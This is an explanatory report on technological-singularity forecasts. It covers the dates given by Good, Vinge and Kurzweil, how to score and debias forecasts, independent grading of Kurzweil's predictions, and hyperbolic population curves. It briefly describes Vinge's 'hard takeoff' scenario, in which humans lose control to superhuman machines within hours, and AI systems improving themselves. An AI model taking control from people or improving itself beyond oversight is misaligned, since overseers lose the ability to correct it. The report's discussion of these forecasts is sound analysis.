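# Overprediction and underprediction in forecasts of a technological singularity, and the habits of thought behind them

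## What singularity forecasts claim, and what it takes to show that they are biased

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, usually driven by machines improving machines, becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. The name comes from mathematics, where the function y = 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value grows without limit as x approaches zero. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased a conversation about ever faster technical change and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the remark and predicted when the singularity would happen.

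Other writers have named dates too, and some of those dates have passed without a singularity. But since 2021, many forecasters have underestimated what artificial intelligence (AI) would soon be able to do. Doubters suspect believers in a singularity of wishful thinking, and believers reply that doubters cannot picture exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in every period.

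A singularity forecast is a singularity hypothesis with a date. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) identifies three components of any such hypothesis: a quantity, such as the intelligence of machines; a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate; and a claim that the growth will end in a break in human history.

### Three forecasts and their dates

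The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human ability far behind. In a passage that Vinge reprints, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

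Vinge's March 1993 essay gives two deadlines. In the abstract, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by March 2023. In the body, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he allowed four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. If the forecast failed, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress. In a 2003 note, included in the reprint *Technological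 Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he still found the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable, but added a stronger objection, that people might have the hardware and never manage to write the software.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects machines of human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. "Human-level" here means that a computer passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Kurzweil has a public bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who expects no machine to pass by then. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms. The publisher's text for Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*,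 keeps to the same timetable.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from his book. He supposes that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing. A year's spending would then buy a billion times as much, or 10²⁶ computations per second, which is also his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10²⁶, so a year's new hardware would provide 10³⁵ computations per second, a billion times the human total. He places the singularity then, rather than in the early 2030s, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not be profound enough at the earlier date. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, could find no reason why a billionfold excess should mark the singularity when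 equality does not, and this choice moves the date by more than ten years. The group also noted that Kurzweil expects brain research to supply the software in time but does not compare the speed of that research with the speed of hardware progress.

Good's date has failed, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's thirty years also passed without any generally accepted superhuman intelligence, although a defender could argue that he predicted only the "means" to create it and that the necessary computers existed by then. His outer limit of 2030 and both of Kurzweil's dates are still in the future. People can also dispute whether a predicted event has happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the world was already "in the singularity", but nobody can assess that claim until he says what would count against it.

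### What machines can do and what they will change

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each predict both what machines will be able to do and what will follow. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine and inferred that it would be the last invention people would need to make. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence and, shortly after it, the end of the human era. Kurzweil dates the two parts separately, expecting a computer to pass the Turing test in 2029 and civilisation to be transformed sixteen years later. One part can come true without the other. For example, a computer might pass the test in 2029 without changing most people's working lives, because firms, laws and supply chains take time to adjust.

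People who forecast as a hobby already give different odds for AI passing tests and for AI succeeding in practice. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on a website that pools its users' probabilities, concerns the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. The pooled answer of 524 forecasters was 85%. The figure was 12% for a related question, whether an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform in a few months before 2030. The comparison is rough, since running a shop also takes ability, but it gives an idea of how far practical success can trail a test result. Many recent forecasts of test results were too low, while forecasts of how AI would change work and the economy have more often been too early.

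### Which way an error points

In this report, "overprediction" and "underprediction" always refer to progress, because someone who "underestimates the time to AI" has overestimated progress, and readers can easily confuse the two. Overprediction means forecasting more than happens, or forecasting it sooner, and underprediction means forecasting less, or later. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast therefore gives a positive number when a quantity is overpredicted but a negative number when a date is, as these invented examples show.

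| Forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system scores 60% by December | 40% | +20 points | Overprediction |
| A system scores 40% by December | 60% | −20 points | Underprediction |
| A machine passes a test in 2010 | 2020 | −10 years | Overprediction |
| A machine passes a test in 2030 | 2020 | +10 years | Underprediction |

If a quantity falls as technology improves, as the price of a computation does, a forecast that is too low is an overprediction, just as a forecast date that is too early is. The words "optimist" and "pessimist" are best avoided, because a person can expect superhuman machines soon and dread them. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results.

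### How to score a forecast

A point forecast names one value, as Kurzweil does with 2045. Its error can be measured once the event occurs, but it doesn't show how surprised Kurzweil would be if the event came in 2060 instead. A probability forecast attaches a number to an event, like the 85% on Metaculus. Good's "more probable than not" is a vaguer version, compatible with both 51% and 99%. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event fell outside 2005–2030, but he didn't say how probable he thought that was. A scenario describes how events might unfold. In the 2013 reprint, Vinge describes a "hard takeoff", in which two states race to build superhuman machines and humans lose control within a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or more. He attaches no probability to either, so neither can be right or wrong in the way a forecast can.

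Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts should fail about 30% of the time. Forecasters can also be calibrated without knowing much. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say 30% every morning and be well calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be wet.

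The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an event that happens coded 1 and one that does not coded 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given to event i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 to three events, and the first and third happen. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16, and the score is their mean, 0.12. Someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Declaring all three events certain gives a worse score, 0.33, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Good's forecast scores above 0.25, since he put the probability above one half and the event did not occur.

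Squaring also removes the direction of the error. A forecaster who gives 0.2 to an event that happens and one who gives 0.8 to an event that fails to happen both score 0.64. Checking for bias requires keeping the sign and comparing the average probability with the share of events that occurred. In the example, the average is 0.60 and the share is 0.67, so the forecaster's probabilities were slightly low on average. If the events were advances in AI, that would be an underprediction, though three events are far too few to establish a bias.

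### When errors amount to a bias

Forecasts are biased when their errors tend to fall on the same side. A single miss cannot show bias, because any error has to be either too high or too low. Suppose an unbiased forecaster's misses are independent and equally likely to be high or low. Five misses will all fall on the same side one time in sixteen (2 × (1/2)⁵). Ten will do so only about one time in five hundred, so chance is a poor explanation for ten misses on the same side.

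The weak part of that calculation is its assumption that the errors are independent. Vinge quotes Good, Kurzweil quotes both, and Vinge and Kurzweil project the same hardware trend. If that trend broke, or if the software never came, their dates would be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians have a simple correction for this. When every pair of errors has the correlation r, n errors carry about as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twenty errors with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 20 / 10.5, or roughly two, independent errors. A long list of failed prophecies can thus be weak evidence of bias, and so can a long list of AI tests on which forecasters guessed too low, if one unexpected advance raised the scores on all of them.

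Unresolved forecasts also distort the record severely. In 2026, a critic can fault Good for naming too early a date but cannot yet say the same of a forecast for 2045. Until the event happens, the only forecasts that can be scored are those whose dates have passed, and all of them are overpredictions. Forecasters will therefore look uniformly overoptimistic, even if half of them have named dates that will turn out to be too late. Those who named later years will count as underpredictors only once the event occurs. A fair test of bias therefore needs questions that resolve on a fixed date and allow forecasters to err in either direction, such as what the best system will score on a given test at the end of a given year.

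### Habits, selection effects and interests

Showing that forecasts err mostly in one direction does not explain why they do. One possible cause is a habit of reasoning. Kurzweil attributes most failures of long-range forecasting to the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that progress will continue at its current rate. He gives the example of biochemists in 1990 who doubted the official goal of transcribing the human genome in fifteen years. A year's work had transcribed only one ten-thousandth of it, and they expected the whole to take a century or longer. He also describes "scientist's pessimism", in which researchers absorbed in today's difficulties forget that better tools are coming. He recognises the opposite error in the investors who inflated the internet bubble of 1997–2000 when they took exponential growth to be instantaneous. If such a habit is real, it should also appear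 in people who have nothing to gain from their forecasts, and on subjects far from AI.

A selection effect comes from which forecasters or forecasts an audience sees, and it needs no faulty reasoning by anyone. Vinge reports on an August 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines under the title "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Most participants agreed that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. Vinge notes that people who attend a meeting with that title are not especially inclined to think the project impossible. Even if every participant reasoned well, a reader who took the majority view for the opinion of the field would be misled. Asking people who did not attend would correct this error, but no amount of sampling will remove a habit of thought that everyone shares.

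A forecaster's interest in being believed is a separate matter. A company raising money gains from a near date, as does an author with a book to sell, while a rival or a professional sceptic may gain from a distant one. Forecasters also grade themselves. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%, while some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). If a forecast changes with the audience or the stake while the evidence stays the same, that is a sign that the interest is influencing it. A motive alone is weak evidence of this, because nearly everyone who knows enough about AI to forecast it has some stake in the answer.

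Explaining why someone believes a forecast does not show that the forecast is false. Good thought human survival depended on the early construction of his machine, and a critic might suspect that hope led him to predict an earlier date. If the critic is right, there is one less reason to rely on Good's word. Suppose a reader gives a singularity by 2045 a probability of 20%, and then meets an author who would have predicted one whatever the facts were. The prediction carries no information, so the reader should stay at 20%, and should not drop to 5% because the author is biased or rise to 60% because he is confident. Similarly, Kurzweil's diagnosis of the linear thinkers may explain why they doubt him, but it does not show whether his curves will continue.

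Thorstad argues against the singularity without using any of this psychology. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and asks whether their intelligence would then go on growing by several orders of magnitude. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

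## How to turn a singularity claim into one that can be checked

Thorstad could leave psychology out of his argument because he had first spelled out what a singularity hypothesis claims. Few forecasters do this. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provides tools for spelling out a forecaster's claims for them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) develops these tools further and tests them on five well-known cases. Both papers use "AI" in its older sense, for a machine whose mental performance is comparable to a person's.

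### Sort the claim and its support

For Armstrong and Sotala, a prediction is anything that narrows what we should expect, with or without a date. They divide predictions about AI into four kinds. The table gives one of their examples of each kind, with an outcome that would refute it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | No computer has passed by the end of 2029 |
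| Scenario | If human-level AI becomes cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | Such AI arrives, and most people keep their jobs |
| Plan | People can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan | An accurate simulation runs and shows no intelligence |
| Statement about the field | Nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology | Somebody builds one without it |

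Good's forecast combines a scenario, the intelligence explosion, with a timeline, the twentieth century. The timeline was wrong, but the scenario remains untested because nobody has built the machine that is supposed to start the explosion.

Forecasters also support their claims in different ways. A causal model predicts a result from its causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters who take the outside view group the case with similar ones and predict from how those turned out. Forecasters also rely on philosophical argument and on the judgement of experts and non-experts.

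Many forecasts mix these, which can hide the weakest part. Suppose an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, and uses Moore's law to predict the date. The trend supports the date at which computers reach that speed, but the link between that speed and AI rests only on the expert's judgement. Such judgement is hard to trust, mainly because AI forecasters almost never find out whether they were right. The 2012 paper also reported that experts' dates look just like those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge.

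### Extract something observable

The next step is to work out what people would see only if the claim were true. One author cited in both papers predicts an "Omega point" in 2040. The date is exact, but nobody can show the forecast is wrong until someone settles what counts as an Omega point.

Philosophical arguments are harder to turn into testable claims. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's makes AI impossible. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove, but Lucas thought people can see that the sentence is true. His argument doesn't name any task at which a machine must fail, so Armstrong and Sotala replace it with the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause difficulties for the builders of advanced AI. Some arguments leave almost nothing observable to test. Bruce Edmonds showed that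 no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. This doesn't rule out superhuman machines, because a program could still outperform every person in every situation that a person will ever meet.

The person extracting a testable claim from a forecast can cheat by overstating an opponent's claim so that it fails, or weakening a friend's so that it is hard to refute. Careful people can also get a claim wrong. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding any of it, and he stressed that this puts no limit on what machines can do. Armstrong and colleagues still extract the prediction that a team building an AI from brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than a team writing ordinary programs. If the ordinary programmers win, that doesn't count against Searle's argument, since he never claimed that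 they would lose. It is safest to have the forecaster accept the rewritten claim before anyone grades it.

### Bring out the hidden assumptions

An argument usually relies on unstated premises. Lucas's argument against AI assumes that a program running on a real machine is more like an ideal reasoner, which proves everything provable in its system, than like a person. People can still reason despite making mistakes and contradicting themselves, and a program might do the same. Stating this premise lets the two sides debate it instead of whether AI is possible.

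The same approach works for Good's argument. His intelligence explosion can happen only if each generation of machines gains enough design ability to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next improvement, which Thorstad doubts. Believers and doubters who agree on everything else could therefore look for evidence on the narrower question of how much research each further improvement takes.

Stating an assumption explicitly makes a forecast weaker, because the forecast no longer applies to futures in which the assumption fails, but it also makes the forecast more likely to be true. Armstrong and Sotala warn that spelling out more and more assumptions can turn a prediction into "a hundred page mess" of special cases. They would stop when most parties agree that the list of assumptions contains the real sources of their disagreement.

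### Change the past and see whether the trend survives

A trend has no stated causes to examine, so the 2012 paper introduces a "counterfactual resiliency" check for trends. The user imagines a slightly different history, changing only things the model ignores, and considers whether the trend would still have appeared.

The economist Robin Hanson treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, agriculture and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to estimate when the next will come. The pattern looks like a poor guide because accidents could have changed the dates. A different climate could have confined early humans to a few regions and delayed agriculture. The ancient Greeks might have started a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal and industrialised later. Moore's law is much less sensitive to such accidents. Armstrong and Sotala found it hard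 to imagine a history in which it failed, as long as a market economy continued and no great catastrophe occurred.

Nobody can rerun history, so the check compares a model with other beliefs about the past. Someone might believe that Protestantism arose by a fluke and was essential to the industrial revolution. Together, those beliefs contradict Hanson's model, but the model could still be right if either belief is wrong. The authors offer the check as a new way to locate disagreements and do not claim that it refutes anything. A model that passes may still fail to predict the future, because a trend that would have survived a different past can run into a physical limit.

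### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala call work "grind" when enough effort and money will reliably finish it. Other goals require insight, meaning ideas that nobody has had yet. People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late but rarely absurdly late, even though making them takes a lot of creative work. By contrast, mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. AI may be even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least know what they have to prove.

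Forecasts that derive AI from Moore's law usually assume that AI needs only grind, not new insight. Vinge's 2003 worry that people might have the hardware but never manage to write the software challenges this assumption. A forecast based on grind justifies a narrower range of dates only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and colleagues thought few forecasters had shown this, but named proposals to copy a human brain in detail as an exception.

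### The Dartmouth plan of 1955

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the summer study at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned for ten men to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems".

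Armstrong and colleagues classify this as a plan that relies on expert judgement and, implicitly, on the outside view. The proposers had often solved hard problems by building a simple model and then elaborating it, and these problems looked similar. They also assumed that what people find difficult is difficult for machines. Since computers already did advanced arithmetic, ordinary language did not seem out of reach. Rochester's IBM 701 had a memory of only 73,728 bits, so expecting intelligence from such machines also meant assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

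A reader in 1955 had little reason to object, because the researchers were the best experts available and had divided the problem into sensible parts. But the tasks proved far harder than they expected, and in 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged that none was complete. Programs that use language fluently exist now, about seventy years after that summer.

How badly the proposal failed depends on how one reads it. Read literally, the proposal predicts an advance of unspecified size on at least one problem, so almost any useful result would satisfy it. Armstrong and colleagues grade a bolder claim, that the tasks would be easy. The four proposers could have avoided this ambiguity by naming something a program would do by September 1956.

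### Dreyfus's attack of 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Armstrong and colleagues classify his criticism as a statement about the field. He supported it with philosophical argument, his judgement as an outsider, and the outside view. He observed that AI projects tended to begin with early success, which led to grand claims, and then run into unexpected difficulties and end in disappointment.

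Extracting Dreyfus's claims is useful because some held up better than others. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and it did. He was also right that the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the unconscious processes by which people recognise objects were real obstacles. But he also wrote that the boundary of what computers can do "may be near", and that nothing could then be done directly towards intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and researchers had found ways around several of his obstacles.

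So Dreyfus was right that progress would stall and wrong that it was close to a permanent limit. Correctly predicting a delay does not show that the goal is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that their own tools would have misled people in 1965, when almost every sign of reliability favoured the experts over Dreyfus. But two famous cases cannot show how often such signs mislead. People remember Dreyfus partly because he was right about so much, while most outsiders who attacked the experts and were wrong have been forgotten.

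### Kurzweil's predictions of 1999

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He relied on a "law of accelerating returns", by which living things, technology and computers all develop at an accelerating pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that the law in its widest form fails the resiliency check, because a meteor impact or a worse Black Death could have shifted the dates greatly. When restricted to computing, where Kurzweil is an expert, it passes about as well as Moore's law.

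His dated predictions also allow a more direct test. He graded those for 2009 himself, twice. Early in 2010 he counted 108 predictions and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these make up 94%. In his full analysis that October, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up his figure of 86%.

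*Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) describes the method of an independent grading that Armstrong organised. He divided the text into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers a list in random order. They marked each statement true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements, almost a third of the group's 531 assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group made 204 assessments on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good works. They chose their own statements and could see each other's answers, so their result is less reliable.

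In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, using 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers returned 3,078 assessments, and 24 of the volunteers graded every statement.

| Grader | Year predicted | What they graded | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Undecided or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 predictions | 94% | 3% | 3% |
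| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 predictions | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 statements | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 statements | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Thirty-four volunteers | 2019 | 105 statements | 24% | 65% | 10% |

(The 2014 paper gives 42% for the nine volunteers, because it adds two rounded figures.) About half of the assessments for 2019 were plainly "false", compared with 32% for 2009.

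Nobody published a measure of agreement among the nine volunteers, but there is one for 2019. With answers numbered from 1 for true to 5 for false, the standard deviation between assessors averaged 0.97 per statement. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the answers were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the assessors said true and half said false. So these assessors agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on five statements, all about lifelike virtual contact between people, and judged all five false.

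Other critics have been harsher. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp, writing for Forbes, found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, but he graded a list from Wikipedia that differs from the 1999 book, so his figure does not belong in the table. Kurzweil is not the only futurist to rate his own forecasts highly. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist's review of his own group's forecasts, rated 66% of them correct and another 22% essentially correct.

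None of these percentages measures skill, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored in 1999. Armstrong and colleagues find 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they admit this is subjective. Easy statements can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads remained conventional. An assessor who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* said this counted as one false prediction and one true one.

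### How vague words and late dates affect the score

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades for his own predictions and the volunteers' grades comes from how each read words like "common". He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct, pointing to phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. He also marks correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboards, because he counts cameras and music players as computers. The volunteers had instructions to read such words as a 1999 reader would have, and to give no benefit of the doubt.

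In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie shows how vague wording can make a forecast hard to check. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear". Taken literally, the forecast failed. If it meant that small devices would take over the work of computers, it had already come true, because many in the audience probably had such devices in their pockets. Rennie also disputes Kurzweil's claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009. He cites a market survey that expected them to have about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. If the original prediction had included a number, such as "a tenth of all chips sold", it could have been checked against sales.

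Kurzweil objects that his critics single out his failures and treat forecasts for a decade as forecasts for a single year. For example, a supercomputer he expected by 2009 was already under construction in 2010, and IBM planned to start it in 2012. He makes the same point about his bet with Kapor. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil will have been off by four years, and critics who say he is wrong by centuries will have been off by much more.

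This is a fair complaint about true-or-false grading, which treats an error of four years like an error of four hundred. But it explains little of the disagreement over the predictions for 2009. Kurzweil's score for himself is still 78% without the late predictions. The volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011, and they gave him barely more than half of that.

The defence also requires the predicted event to be getting closer. Luu gives a counterexample in which Kurzweil expected in 2001 that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, but by 2016 had moved the date to 2029, a slip of eighteen years in fifteen. Regrading his other predictions later could help show which were late and which were wrong. If Kurzweil is simply ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. Graders would still have to check why a prediction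 came true. He predicted that most meetings would take place remotely, and in 2020 this arguably came true for a while because of a pandemic.

### A vague statement rewritten

This claim is invented but typical: "In the 2030s AI will begin to improve itself, and soon afterwards the world will change beyond recognition." It combines a timeline with a scenario and doesn't define "improve itself", "soon" or "beyond recognition". Three questions cover much of what it seems to mean.

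1. By the end of 2039, will an AI system have built a better successor with no human work after the opening instruction? Outside evaluators choose a secret set of tasks in advance and check the records for human help. The successor must solve at least half of the tasks that the first system failed, using the same computing power. If nobody has published such a trial by the deadline, the answer is no.
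2. Will AI progress at least twice as fast in 2038–2039 as in 2030–2031? The measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best system completes half the time. Speed is the number of times this length doubles in two years. A named institute makes the measurements with the same method throughout, and the question lapses if the systems outgrow its longest tasks.
3. Will world output, after inflation, grow by more than 10% in each of two consecutive years before 2050? The World Bank's first published figures decide. Requiring two years reduces the chance that a rebound from a war or a pandemic will count.

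A forecaster can then attach probabilities to the answers. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) grades his own forecasts, which take a form that would suit these questions too. He writes "no earlier than" one date, "by" another, or both, so he can be wrong in either direction. Giving a probability for each of several deadlines, say 2035, 2040 and 2045, would answer Kurzweil's complaint, because a forecast that is a little late would score better than one that is decades late.

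The rewritten claim leaves out much of the original. The original sentence suggests that self-improvement would cause the growth, but three answers of "yes" would not show that it had. The second question may become unusable when progress is fastest, because that is when systems are most likely to become too capable for its tasks to measure. The third question is about economic growth rather than a transformed world. People could remain firmly in control while output grew by 10% a year, or lose control while it grew by 3%. And if the human era ended, as Vinge thought it might, the World Bank would no longer publish the figures needed to answer the third question.

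## How to test a curve that seems to end in the near future

Once a claim names something measurable, a forecaster can plot it and extend the curve. Some curves reach infinity within a few decades, which seems to give a date without relying on expert opinion. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois drew a curve for world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Other writers have drawn similar curves through major historical events, which seem to come faster and faster and to converge in this century.

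### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let N be the size of whatever is growing and dN/dt the speed at which it grows. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the size:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N = N₀e^(rt)

Here N₀ is the size at the start, r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The quantity doubles in a fixed time, about 35 years if it grows by 2% a year. People tend to underestimate how enormous it can become (exponential growth bias), but it is finite on every date, because infinitely many doublings of equal length would take forever.

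Logistic growth adds a ceiling, M:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M), which gives N = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − tₘ)))

The curve looks like a stretched S, and the quantity reaches half the ceiling at date tₘ. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, so early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

In hyperbolic growth, the speed is proportional to the square of the size:

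dN/dt = N²/C, which gives N = C / (tₛ − t)

In the hyperbolic curve N = C/(tₛ − t), C is a constant and tₛ is the date of the singularity. As t approaches tₛ, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. If the singularity is 100 years away, N doubles in the first 50 years, again in the next 25 and again in the next 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years. An exponential curve that also doubles in the first 50 years only quadruples over the full 100.

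The exponent doesn't have to be two. If a quantity N grows at a speed proportional to N raised to any fixed power greater than one, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Good's intelligence explosion has this form if each gain in ability raises the percentage rate at which machines improve. If improvement gets harder just as fast as the machines get better, the percentage rate stays constant, and growth is exponential with no end date.

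Plotting 1/N against time, where N is the growing quantity, helps to distinguish hyperbolic, exponential and logistic growth. The physicist Victor Yakovenko uses this plot in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. An exponential curve bends and approaches zero without reaching it, and a logistic curve levels off above zero.

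### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students began with an objection to the logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted that it describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for food and space. But people can communicate and form coalitions. The authors treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature, and supposed that this player gets better as it gets larger. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

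growth rate = a₀N^(1/k), which gives N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

When k is 1, this is the hyperbola described above. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit put t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K at 1.79 × 10¹¹ (± 0.14 × 10¹¹) and k at 0.990 (± 0.009):

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

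The estimates differed from the formula by about 7% on average (the root mean square deviation), a close fit for two thousand years of rough counts. The formula also implies that the population doubles in about half of the time remaining before 2026.87. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

For 2020, the time remaining is 6.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 6.74, and 179 billion divided by 6.74 is 26.6 billion people. The table compares the calculated populations for 2020 and three other years with the recorded ones.

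| Year | Formula | Record | Formula divided by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | about 6.2 billion | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 46.9 billion | 8.06 billion | 5.8 |

The recorded figure for 1960 is Worldometer's, given in Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024), and the one for 2023 is the World Bank's, which Yakovenko uses. The other two are interpolations. Dotyk's *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026* quotes a United Nations count of two billion people added since 1998 and one billion since 2010. The total was then about 8 billion, so it must have been about 6 billion in 1998 and 7 billion in 2010.

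The formula was slightly too low in 1960 and far too high by 2020. Even with t₀ moved to the late end of its margin of error and the other constants unchanged, it gives 14.8 billion for 2020, almost twice the recorded figure.

A plain exponential would have been much more accurate. The formula's growth rate for 1960 is about 1.5% a year. At that constant rate, the formula's 1960 population would have reached 7.1 billion in 2023, 12% below the recorded figure. This was partly luck, since real growth was not constant, but the comparison shows how much of the error came from assuming that the growth rate would keep rising. News reports often blur this distinction. For example, UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describes the failed model as exponential.

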